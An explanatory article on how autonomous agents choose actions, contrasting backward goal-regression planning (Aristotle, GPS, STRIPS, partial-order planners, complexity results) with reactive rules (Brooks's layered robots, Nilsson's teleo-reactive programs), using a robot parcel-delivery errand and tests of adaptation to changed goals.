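# Planning backward from goals and acting by reactive rules in autonomous agents

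## Two ways an agent can decide what to do

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal, that senses its surroundings and acts on them without someone steering each move. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience distinguish two ways an agent can choose its next action. It can plan, by working out what its actions would lead to and choosing accordingly, or it can behave reactively, by applying rules that link situations directly to actions without predicting what will follow.

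A robot has to deliver a parcel to room B. It stands in the corridor outside, with the parcel on the floor beside it. The door is locked, and the key hangs on a hook within reach. The robot can hold the key and the parcel at the same time, and it has four actions.

| Action | What must already hold | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Key on the hook | Robot holds the key |
| Unlock the door | Robot holds the key, door locked | Door unlocked |
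| Pick up the parcel | Parcel beside the robot | Robot holds the parcel |
| Go through the door | Door unlocked | Robot on the other side, with whatever it holds |

A *state* is a description of how things stand: where the robot, the key and the parcel are, and whether the door is locked. Only eight states can occur in this errand. The *goal* is a condition the agent is meant to bring about, here "the parcel is in room B", and one of the eight states satisfies it. A *plan* is a set of future actions, fully or partly ordered, that the agent chooses because it predicts they will reach the goal. The robot has to take the key before it unlocks the door, and unlock the door before it goes through, but it can pick up the parcel at any point before the last step, so three orderings of the same four actions work. A *world model* is information for predicting which state follows from a given state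 and action. The table above is a world model, and so is a neural network that has learned to make the same predictions.

In this literature, a *policy* is any mapping from situations to actions, however the agent computes it, so even a list of reflexes is a policy. A *reactive rule* has the form "in this situation, do this", and the agent applies it without predicting the result. An example is "if the door is locked and the key is in hand, turn the key". Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, call this a condition–action rule and give the example of a driver who brakes when the brake lights of the car in front come on. A robot could complete the whole errand with rules like these without storing any information about what turning a key does.

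### What the contrast runs together

Planning backward from a goal and acting by reactive rules differ in the direction of the reasoning, in when the reasoning happens, and in whether the agent represents outcomes at all. Two agents can differ in some of these respects but not others.

To reason backward (also known as goal regression), the robot would begin from "the parcel is in room B" and work out what could bring that about, then what that would require, until it reached something it could do now. In forward search, it begins in the corridor, where it can take the key or pick up the parcel, and uses its model to predict the state each action would produce. It then predicts again from each of those states. In one branch, it goes through the door without the parcel, which does not achieve the goal. In another, it finds a state with the parcel in room B after four actions, and it then carries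 out those actions. The robot uses the goal only to recognise success during the search. This is still planning, because the robot chooses its actions by working out what they would lead to. An objection to backward reasoning may therefore not apply to planning in general, and evidence that a system plans does not show that it plans backward.

When the search happens is a separate matter. The robot could search again every morning, or it could search once, record the best action for each of the eight states, and use that list from then on. Russell and Norvig describe their braking driver in similar terms. Nothing in the driver's program considers the future, because the designer has already computed the correct action for the various cases.

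A machine can do this advance work for itself. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), describes a program named Dyna-Q that learns a model of a maze as it moves. Between real steps, it simulates others using that model, and it uses both kinds of experience to adjust a stored value for each action in each state. To move, it usually takes the action with the highest stored value. In a maze of 47 states, a version that simulated 50 steps for every real one needed three runs to get close to the best route, while a version without simulation needed about 25.

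Sutton and Barto say that Dyna-Q is always both a planner and a reactive system, and they think people on each side have exaggerated the contrast. That seems right for Dyna-Q, which never stops planning and gradually updates its stored values when its model changes. It is less convincing for a robot with a finished list and no model, because the planning that produced the list is over and the robot cannot restart it.

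Agents also differ in whether they represent outcomes. Forward search requires a world model, and a bare rule has none. Russell and Norvig describe an intermediate case, a driver that has to keep track of cars it cannot currently see. To do this, it needs information about the effects of its own actions, for instance that moving to the right leaves a gap in the lane it came from. It still picks its manoeuvres by rule, so it has a world model but does not use it to compare possible actions.

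Other systems store predictions about the future that are less detailed than a world model. Many reinforcement learners store one number for each state or action, which is the total reward they expect from then on. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues describe these numbers as cached values in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). A cached value doesn't record which future states will produce the reward. Learners that rely on cached values are called "model-free", and those that compute values from a world model are called "model-based".

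### Why familiar behaviour cannot settle it

Suppose two robots do the errand. One searches forward each time, and the other follows the eight-entry list that such a search produced, which gives an action for each situation. They take the same actions in the same order. If someone puts the key back on the hook halfway through, both take it down again, because the list covers that state too. An observer could not tell the robots apart even after a long time, because watching shows only which action each robot takes in each situation.

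Russell and Norvig point out that an agent's behaviour depends only on what it has sensed so far, so a sufficiently long table could in principle describe any agent. They use a calculator's square-root function to show the difference between a mapping and the method that produces it. A short program can find the root by successive approximation, and a big enough table of roots would give the same digits. Response time might hint at which method is in use, but not reliably, since a fast calculation can finish before a slow lookup.

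Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a clear version of the problem in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He imagines two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One works from the board and the rules using minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to the end of the game, scores the final boards, and picks the move with the best result it can guarantee against a perfect opponent. The other looks up its move in a table that has one for every position.

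Now reverse the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player goes on playing perfectly. The table player goes on making what used to be good moves, and loses to anyone halfway competent. (Minimax, incidentally, is forward search. It carries scores back from the final boards, but it finds those boards by playing forward from the present position, so Shah's example separates planning from stored rules and has no bearing on backward reasoning as such.)

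Shah concludes from this that we credit an agent with a goal in order to predict what it will do in circumstances it has not met before. He concedes that he has no theory of which goals should count. One is needed because the goal "follow this particular table" would fit the table player perfectly but predict nothing of interest. In the comments, a reader objected that making the table, or even specifying it, must have taken goal-directed work. Shah agreed that some goal had determined the table's contents, but replied that this goal need not be inside the system. That seems right, and the goal's location matters in the reversal because the table player cannot compute a new table, though whoever computed the original could.

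### The test by changed goals

Shah's reversal generalises to a test of whether an agent's behaviour adapts, without retraining, when its goal or the outcomes of its actions change.

If the goal of the errand changes to an unlocked door with the parcel still in the corridor, the searching robot takes the key, unlocks the door and stops, while the robot with the list still carries the parcel through. Russell and Norvig make the same comparison with an automated taxi. A goal-based taxi can work out new turns when it is given a new destination, while a reflex taxi needs a new set of rules for each destination. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, which adjusts every manoeuvre that depends on braking, but the reflex taxi's designer has to rewrite many rules. Psychologists run a related test, called outcome devaluation, on animals and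 people. They make a reward unwanted and observe whether the subject stops doing the action that earned it.

The test looks for a change in the policy rather than success at the task, because a robot can succeed without changing its policy. For example, the door might have a lock that snaps shut again unless the robot walks straight through. Once the searching robot's model includes this, it picks up the parcel before it unlocks the door. If the other robot's list puts unlocking first, that robot unlocks the door, picks up the parcel, finds the door locked again, unlocks it with the key it still holds, and goes through. It delivers the parcel one step later than the searching robot, and its list has not changed.

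In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a formal definition on this idea, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. A mouse that heads right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that heads left finds it with probability 0.3. These two probabilities swap if the chance that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, or if the chance of slipping rises to 0.75. A mouse that learns of either change and starts heading left is an agent under this definition.

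By the same standard, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. A policy that was produced by reinforcement learning and no longer learns is generally not an agent either. But an engineer who knew about the rewired heater would have designed a different thermostat, and a training process run in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and they also count the policy's training process as one. This use of "agent" is narrower than the ordinary one, under which the thermostat qualifies simply because it senses and acts. The result of the test depends on what is counted as part of the system, and the condition "without retraining" limits the system to the finished product.

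The phrase also cannot be taken strictly, since no system can adapt to a change it has no information about. Russek and colleagues let the subject learn about the change where it happens, for example that a passage is now blocked, but do not let it travel the routes leading there again before the test. Under these conditions, model-based methods can choose correctly on the first attempt, while model-free methods in general cannot. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in learning speed.

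### What a pass or a failure shows

A planner will fail if it gets no information about a change in its environment, so a failure counts against planning only if the agent had that information. Sutton and Barto describe Dyna agents that learn a route around the left side of a barrier before a shorter route opens on the right after 3,000 steps. Two of the three agents they tried never switched. Their models did not include the shortcut, and the more they planned with those models, the less likely they were to find it. The agent that did find it had an added incentive to retry actions it had not taken for a long time.

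A system can also adapt when its goal changes but fail to adapt when the effects of its actions change. Russek and colleagues examine a scheme called the successor representation, in which the agent stores, for each pair of states s and s′, a number M(s, s′). This is how often it expects to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is then the sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′), where R(s′) is the reward at s′. If a reward moves, the agent updates R and gets the correct values at once, without search. If a barrier goes up, M still includes visits along the blocked route, so the agent may keep heading for it.

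An agent that has a world model can still fail the test. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen and colleagues (2020) devised a version for learning programs. The environment has two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2, and the program learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The first reward then drops to 1. While the program learns of this change, it starts every run inside a small zone around that end point and cannot leave, so it must use its model to work out what the change means for the rest of the environment. MuZero, which learns a model and searches with it, failed to do this even on simple tasks. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reported the same failure in two other model-based programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2.

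Those programs date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still of interest. Wan and colleagues compared three simple methods in a small grid world. All three learned a model and did about equally well before the change, but only one switched to the other end point afterwards. One of the two that failed updated only the value of its current state, so what it learned about the change never reached states outside the zone. The other predicted two steps ahead from a single action, so its predictions were based on the old policy for the second step. A model-free learner scored higher than both after the change because it kept going to the devalued end point and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists the representation of outcomes and the adaptation of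 behaviour as separate conditions for agency, and these results are a good reason to keep them separate.

Passing the test can also mislead. If Shah's table player had a second table for the reversed game and a sensor that detects which rule is in force, it would handle the reversal without looking ahead. The two tables together would form a small goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the current goal and the situation as input. To rule this out, the tester has to pick a change that neither the designer nor the training covered. That is easy for a robot with eight entries in its list, but much harder for a system trained on more experience than anyone can inspect.

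## The case for reasoning backward from the goal

A robot that plans the parcel errand by searching forward has to consider actions before it can tell whether they matter. It can avoid much of this by starting from the goal, "the parcel is in room B", and working out which actions would put it there.

### From Aristotle to STRIPS

Aristotle described reasoning backward from a goal in the fourth century BC, in Book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thinks we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing as given and considers how to achieve it. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best one. If there is only one, he asks how to get it, and then how to get whatever that requires, until he reaches something he can do himself. Aristotle compares this to analysing a construction in geometry, and remarks that the last step in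 the analysis is the first to come about. If the doctor runs into something impossible, such as needing money he cannot get, he gives up.

This is already most of a planning algorithm, with a step to repeat and conditions for stopping in success or failure. But Aristotle did not think all action happens this way. He noted that nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet, because nobody is in doubt about it, and that a person who always deliberated would never stop.

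Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a related method, means-ends analysis, into a computer program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that would reduce that difference. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program treats in the same way.

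Fikes and Nilsson (1971) adapted this strategy in *STRIPS* for a robot that moved boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. Their program describes a state as a set of logical statements and an action in three parts: a precondition, a *delete list* of statements that may stop being true, and an *add list* of statements that become true. For example, before the robot can push a box from one place to another, both must be at the starting place. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at the destination.

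The lists avoid a difficulty called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note, that a previous system by Cordell Green used logic for everything, including the effects of actions. Green therefore had to state what each action left unchanged, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After every simulated move, the system might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. STRIPS lists only the changes and assumes that everything else stays the same.

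STRIPS, often cited as the classic backward planner, searches both backward and forward. It first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" and looks for actions whose effects would let the proof continue. The preconditions of such an action become a new subgoal. As soon as STRIPS finds an action whose preconditions hold, it simulates that action and reconsiders its remaining goals from the resulting state. In the parcel errand, it could reason back from the parcel to the unlocked door and from there to the key, simulate taking the key, and continue planning from a state in which the robot has the key. Fikes and Nilsson say that this combines many of the advantages of forward and backward search.

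Strict regression works only with conditions and never simulates anything. A condition such as "the door is unlocked" covers every state in which the door is unlocked, wherever the key is.

### The regression step

Let G be the current goal, written as a set of facts that must all hold. An action is worth considering as the last step if it adds at least one fact in G and deletes none of them. The planner then replaces G with a new goal:

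G′ = (G − facts the action adds) + the action's preconditions

If G′ holds just before the action, G will hold just after it. This relies on the STRIPS assumption that an action changes nothing outside its lists, so the facts in G that the action does not add carry over unchanged.

Going through the door moves the parcel only if the robot is holding it, so to apply this to the errand, we make "carry the parcel through the door" a separate action with two preconditions. The planner then goes through this table from top to bottom.

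| Action considered | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| None yet (the goal itself) | Parcel in room B |
| Carry the parcel through | Robot holds the parcel, door unlocked |
| Pick up the parcel | Parcel beside the robot, door unlocked |
| Unlock the door | Parcel beside the robot, robot holds the key, door locked |
| Take the key | Parcel beside the robot, door locked, key on the hook |

Everything in the last row is true at the start, so the planner stops. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives the plan: take the key, unlock the door, pick up the parcel, carry it through. The planner could equally have dealt with the door before the parcel, which would have given one of the other orderings. (If it kept going until it had covered every state, and stored the action for each, it would have a universal plan.)

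### How much work the direction saves

Suppose the corridor also contains a lamp, a lift and other things, so that the robot has ten possible actions at every step. There are then 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences of four actions, and a blind forward search is as likely to try switching on the lamp as taking the key. A backward search ignores the lamp because no condition in the table involves it. If two actions are relevant at each step, it has only 2⁴ = 16 sequences to examine. For a plan of eight steps, the figures are 100 million and 256. Fikes and Nilsson rejected the simple method of applying every applicable action because they expected robots to have a great many.

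The saving depends on the goal involving only a small part of the situation. It is also smaller than it appears from these numbers, because many sequences lead to the same state. Switching on the lamp and then taking the key has the same result as doing them in the other order, and a program that records the states it has visited needs to continue from that state only once. In the original errand, such a program would have to examine at most eight states.

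Forward search can also be more efficient than backward search. Suppose there are 30 parcels and 40 rooms, and the goal is to get any parcel into any room. If the robot is standing next to a parcel and an open door, a forward search will find a two-step plan among at most 100 sequences. But 1,200 combinations of parcel and room satisfy the goal, so a backward search that treats each as a separate goal has 1,200 starting points, most of them useless.

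A planner can reduce this problem by leaving the choice open. In one of Nilsson and Fikes's examples, the goal is to push a box to a certain place, without specifying which box. This works when the goal states share a simple description. Checkmate in chess is a much worse case, because a vast number of positions count as checkmate, no short list of facts about where the pieces stand describes them all, and hardly any of them can arise within a few moves of the current position. It makes more sense to start from the current position and search forward.

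### Why a rational agent would need to plan

The amount of search required is one reason to begin from the goal. Another comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who argues in *Planning Agents* that planning is essential to rational agency. A rational agent must be able to select actions and perform them. It selects them by planning and performs them by carrying out its plans, so in his view these two abilities make it a rational agent.

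Pollock's argument won't persuade anyone who favours reactive rules, because it relies on the premise that agents select actions by planning, which is what they dispute. Russell and Norvig's driver, who brakes when the car in front does, selects an action without a plan.

His discussion of what an agent needs to know contains a better argument. Suppose someone wants to feed a cat. Normally they can open a can, put the food in a bowl and put the bowl in front of the cat. But this won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. The list of consequences is endless too. For example, feeding the cat makes it slightly heavier, which people normally ignore, but this matters a great deal if the cat is balanced on a board that is about to give way.

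No agent can store all of this in advance as preconditions and effects. Pollock argues that people start from what they are trying to achieve and use it to decide which parts of their general knowledge to think about. On this view, backward reasoning both shortens the search through known actions and determines which facts about those actions the agent works out.

Pollock directs the argument at STRIPS. Whoever writes the lists for each action must already have a good idea of how to solve the problem to know what belongs on them. The same argument applies to reactive rules, because whoever writes them has to foresee which features of a situation will matter. A defender of rules could reply that the writer only needs to foresee the common cases, as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes in the others. That reply seems fair for a dropped parcel, but less so for the cat on the board.

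Pollock thinks an agent should leave some details out of its initial plan, because it will learn things along the way that it could not have known when it made the plan. Someone who decides to make coffee might plan to walk to the kitchen without planning where to put their feet, and may wait until they get there to decide whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first.

### Goals that interfere with each other

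Most goals have several parts. *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 1998) gives the example of needing both a match and tinder to light a fire. A single action rarely provides both, so the natural approach is to make a plan for each part and then merge the two plans, leaving the order of their steps open wherever it doesn't matter.

Two plans that work separately may not work together. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

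The robot has to undo whichever part of the goal it completes first in order to achieve the other. If it first works on getting A onto B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it puts B on C first, that takes only one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the robot has to take B off C to get at it.

The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. This uses the same moves as the two separate plans, but the single move for "B on C" has to come between the two moves for "A on B". A planner that must finish one part before starting the other cannot find this solution.

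Strict regression has no such difficulty, because it tracks both parts of the goal together. If the last step is moving A onto B, then before that step B must be on C, and A and B must have nothing on top of them. The step before it can be moving B onto C, and the step before that can be moving C off A. The conditions that remain all hold in the starting state.

Planners split a goal into separate conditions mainly for efficiency. At each step, strict regression has to consider actions relevant to any of its current conditions. A *partial-order planner* takes one condition at a time, considers only the actions that could achieve it, and decides later when to do them. This cuts the number of options at each step roughly by a factor of the average number of open conditions, which can be large.

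To stop the parts from interfering, the planner records which step supplies each condition and which step needs it. In the block puzzle, B starts with nothing on top of it and must stay clear until the robot moves it onto C. Putting A on B would cover B, so the planner orders that move later. Putting B on C too early would cover C before the robot has moved it off A, so the planner puts the move of C first. These two constraints fix the order of all three moves.

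This method assumes that the planner can always determine whether one step would interfere with another. With add and delete lists it can, because it only has to check the lists. Pollock argues that an agent in a complex environment may not be able to, because this can require open-ended reasoning about the world, and no procedure is guaranteed to confirm that two actions don't interfere, even when they don't. An agent that refused to adopt a merged plan until it had ruled out interference could wait forever.

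Pollock therefore proposes that planning should be *defeasible*, meaning that the agent accepts the merged plan provisionally and withdraws or repairs it if it later finds a conflict. He built a planner that works this way in OSCAR, his software architecture for rational agents. Such an agent may start to carry out a plan before finding a flaw in it. But agents with incomplete knowledge run that risk anyway, and Pollock thinks human plans fail more often from incomplete beliefs than from false ones.

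### How hard planning can get

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers began to prove how difficult planning is in the worst case. In *Planning For Conjunctive Goals* (1987), David Chapman condensed earlier partial-order planners into a program named TWEAK and proved that it was correct (its plans always work) and complete (it can find a plan whenever there is one). But Chapman, who later joined the attack on the idea of plans as programs, also proved theorems that he thought suggested efficient general-purpose planning is impossible with more expressive descriptions of actions.

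One of these theorems concerns whether a given condition will hold at a given point in a partly ordered plan, whichever order the agent chooses. A program can answer this quickly for simple actions, but Chapman showed that the question becomes NP-hard when an action's effects depend on the situation. For example, going through a door moves a parcel only if the robot is holding it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

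The result is narrower than it sounds, because a planner does not have to answer Chapman's question. UCPOP, a later partial-order planner, handles actions of this sort by adding constraints until nothing can disturb the conditions it relies on. It never has to evaluate an arbitrary half-ordered plan. (It still has to find the right constraints, which can take a very long search.)

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists, given a finite list of facts that can each be true or false, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for them. The result still holds if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

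A small problem can need an enormous plan. Suppose 30 facts represent the digits of a binary counter, and the only available actions increase the counter by one. A plan to get from all zeros to all ones then needs 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or more than a billion, regardless of the search direction.

These results apply to the planning problem itself, whatever the method of solving it, so they count no more against backward search than against forward search. They also concern the worst case among all problems the language can express. Stacking blocks is an easier case. A robot can build the goal towers by putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Bylander also identified restrictions under which planning becomes tractable.

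PSPACE-completeness is also a coarse measure of difficulty. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* points out that deciding whether a plan exists, finding the shortest plan and finding the lowest-cost plan are all PSPACE-complete. In practice, some of these tasks can be much harder than others. The robot with the blocks can easily find *some* plan with the method above, but that plan may be far from the shortest.

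Theorists have still not settled the complexity of some of the simplest planning problems. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which every action has one precondition and one effect. These are known to be NP-hard, but it remains open whether they are also in NP, a class that lies within PSPACE, which would make them NP-complete. Edelkamp and colleagues investigate this partly by running a solver on small instances.

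In practice, planners have solved problems far too large to search exhaustively. By 1999, BLACKBOX could find a 105-action plan in six minutes for a logistics problem with 10¹⁶ possible states. It built on an earlier planner, GRAPHPLAN, which first works forward to find which facts could be true after one step, two steps and so on, and notes pairs that cannot be true together. Once all parts of the goal appear without a known conflict, GRAPHPLAN searches backward through this record for a plan.

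### Searching forward with guidance from the goal

Many later planners search forward from the present state, partly because regression can produce goals that are impossible to achieve. In the blocks example, suppose the planner considers moving A from C onto B as the last step of the tower. This adds "A on B" and deletes nothing in the goal, so it passes the test. But the new goal requires both A and B to be on C, which has room for only one block. Unless the planner is given this constraint, it will keep searching for ways to reach an impossible state. Forward search never reaches such states because it simulates possible actions starting from a real one. Simulation also makes complicated actions easier to handle, since computing what an action does to a fully described state is usually simpler than working out every condition under which it would have the desired result.

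Working backward had the advantage of ignoring the lamp. A forward planner can get much the same benefit from a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One common way to compute this estimate is to assume that actions never delete anything, so whatever becomes true stays true, and count the actions needed to reach the goal. This simplified problem is much easier because achieving one part of the goal can no longer interfere with another.

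The Sussman anomaly shows how this works. At the start, the robot has three possible moves. Putting C on the table leaves two more actions in the simplified problem, while putting C on B or B on C leaves three, so the planner puts C on the table. Of the six moves then possible, only putting B on C lowers the estimate to one. Three moves are possible after that, and putting A on B completes the tower. The planner examines twelve states and never backtracks, even though it searches forward and the puzzle was designed to be difficult for planners.

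The same method would also work for the corridor. The planner would compute estimates for ten possible actions at each of four steps, making 40 estimates in total. Switching on the lamp would not lower the estimate, so the planner would not pursue it and would never generate the 10,000 sequences. This considerably weakens the original comparison, which was between a backward search that uses the goal and a forward search that ignores it until the end.

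Estimates can mislead, however. A robot with a limited battery may appear close to its goal because actions in the simplified problem use no charge, and the planner can follow that estimate a long way before it finds that the robot would be stranded. It then has to go back and try other states, and in the worst case it must still search exponentially many.

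## The case for acting by reactive rules

A planner needs a description of the present state before it can search in either direction. In the parcel errand, the table gave this description as a list of facts such as "door locked". A real robot gets sonar echoes or a camera image, and turning these into facts can be harder than the planning that follows. It also takes time, and someone may move the parcel before the robot has finished.

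Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that AI researchers had skipped the difficult part. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) summarizes Brooks's complaint that they defined neat formal models of the world, assumed the senses could somehow build them, and then worked on planning inside them.

### The world as its own model

In the usual design, one part of a robot builds a model from sensor readings, another plans with it, and a third carries out the plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, instead divided the robot by activity into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The layers run at the same time and exchange very little information.

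Allen, the first robot he built this way, had three layers. The lowest kept it from hitting things by stopping it if something was directly ahead and steering it away from anything that came close. The middle layer made it wander in a new random direction every ten seconds or so. The top layer made it look for distant places and head towards them.

A higher layer worked by altering signals in the layers below. The lowest layer computed a push away from nearby obstacles. The middle layer added this push to its random direction and sent the result to the motors, overriding the lowest layer's command. When the top layer chose a destination, its direction replaced the random one, but the middle layer still added the push, so the robot swerved around anyone who stepped in front of it. The top layer measured how far the robot had actually travelled and kept correcting the direction, without predicting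 these swerves. Brooks reports that his robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would therefore carry on as if it had found the can itself.

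Brooks's slogan for this approach was that the world is its own best model. A stored model takes effort to build and goes out of date, whereas a robot can get the current information it needs by looking again. A robot also needs very little information for any one activity. Kirsh gives the example of a robot that has to enter doors. If all the doors in the building have right angles, the robot may need to detect only a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions.

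Brooks said he rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed partial models of the world. The record that his robot Allen kept of how far it had travelled seems to be one such model. A later article that reuses his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this answer to critics, who often thought he opposed all representation.

Brooks also argued from the timing of evolution. Insects appeared hundreds of millions of years ago, while human reasoning and expert knowledge are very recent, so he inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and react. This is weak evidence, because reasoning may have depended on something else that had to develop first. Kirsh suggests this was language. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their abilities could grow much faster than genetic change allows,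 which might explain why the higher mental skills took so little time to develop.

### Ordered rules that lead to a goal

Allen had no particular job to finish, but the parcel robot does. Nils Nilsson, who had helped to design STRIPS, proposed a way of writing reactive rules for such jobs in 1994. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes a program as an ordered list of conditions K and actions a:

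K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …, Kₘ → aₘ

The agent goes down a list of conditions, each paired with an action, and performs the action for the first condition that is true. The first condition, K₁, is the goal, and its action, a₁, is to do nothing. The agent checks every condition continuously, so an action such as moving forward lasts only while its condition is the first true one.

In one of Nilsson's simulations, a robot has to grab a bar. It turns until it faces a spot on a line through the middle of the bar, moves until it reaches that line, turns to face the bar, moves until the bar is within reach, and grabs it. The robot always follows the first rule in its list whose condition is true, and each action makes the condition of a higher rule true. If another robot knocks it off the line, the first true condition becomes the one for an earlier step, so the robot repeats that step.

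Nilsson calls such a list *universal* if each condition below K₁ is the weakest one under which its action will bring about some condition higher up, and at least one condition in the list is always true. A universal list always reaches its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution. With occasional errors, it still reaches the goal eventually, as long as the environment does not interfere too often.

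The parcel errand needs five rules. The last column of this table gives the conditions from the backward derivation in the previous section.

| First true condition | Action | Condition in the backward derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel in room B | Stop | Parcel in room B |
| Robot holds the parcel, door unlocked | Carry the parcel through | Robot holds the parcel, door unlocked |
| Door unlocked | Pick up the parcel | Parcel beside the robot, door unlocked |
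| Robot holds the key | Unlock the door | Parcel beside the robot, robot holds the key, door locked |
| Anything else | Take the key | Parcel beside the robot, door locked, key on the hook |

If nobody interferes, the robot works its way up the table from the bottom and delivers the parcel in four actions, exactly as the planner did.

Suppose a colleague unlocks the door before the robot has touched the key. The first true condition is now "door unlocked", so the robot picks up the parcel and carries it through without taking the key. The robot could not have reached this state on its own, because it needs the key to unlock the door. The state is therefore not among the eight in the original errand, and a list with one entry for each of those eight would have no action for it. The five rules cover it because the condition for picking up the parcel does not mention the key.

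Suppose the colleague locks the door again when the robot is already holding the parcel and the key. The robot unlocks the door and goes through. It doesn't need to notice that anything has gone wrong or make a new plan. If it had never taken the key, it would take it first.

If the destination changes to room C, the robot still carries the parcel into room B and stops there, because the goal is built into the rules. Nilsson's programs can avoid this by using variables. His program for driving to a location has three rules: stop if already there, move if facing it, and otherwise turn. The location is a variable, so it can change while the robot is driving. A similar list of rules for delivering a parcel to any room would be a goal-conditioned policy, and it would work for room C if the same key opened its door. If room C were upstairs, the robot would also need rules for the lift, whereas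 a planner would need only a description of what the lift does.

The conditions in the two columns match because Nilsson expects programmers to write these lists by working backward from the goal. Someone has done the regression in advance, and the robot only has to check which conditions hold. (A planner can also do it and compile the result into rules.)

The rules leave out some of the conditions in the derivation. Some omissions are harmless. For example, the rule for unlocking the door doesn't need to check that the door is locked, because the robot only gets to that rule if it is. Other omissions rely on assumptions. If someone takes the key away, the last condition, "anything else", still applies, and the robot keeps reaching for an empty hook. If the last condition were "key on the hook" instead, no rule would apply, which would at least be a sign that the robot needed help.

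Nilsson's group also programmed a real robot to follow walls and corridors. It kept going despite extreme errors in its range readings, people in the hallway and deliberate attempts to confuse it. A drawback of this robustness was that programs often worked rather well despite containing mistakes, which came to light only when someone used the programs as parts of larger ones. The robot also spent much of its computing time on conditions that were irrelevant at that moment. Edinburgh Robotics' *Programming Robotic Agents* describes a later extension of the method, called TeleoR, in which several tasks run at once and share a robot's resources without blocking each other.

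### Rules selected for their outcomes

The parcel robot has a rule for turning the key because its programmer knew what turning it would do, but the robot never considers that outcome.

Evolution can select rules in the same way without anyone knowing why they work. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants). People like sugar because, when calories were scarce, those who liked it tended to leave more descendants. But people don't eat sweet things to have descendants, and they still enjoy them when the calories are bad for them or when a sweetener contains none. An agent that pursued fitness would stop eating sweet things once it learned that doing so didn't help it leave descendants.

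Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the parcel robot, like the thermostat, is not an agent on its own, but it is one together with its programmer, who would have written different rules if the door had a keypad. Kenton and colleagues contrast such systems with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since a wider pipe would not have led to a bigger rock.

They also apply the definition inside a single learning system. In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. If actions start to have different effects on the environment, the critic's best predictions change directly, while the actor's behaviour changes only because the predictions do. Treating the critic as the only decision-maker would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its environment, because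 the critic is trained only to predict accurately.

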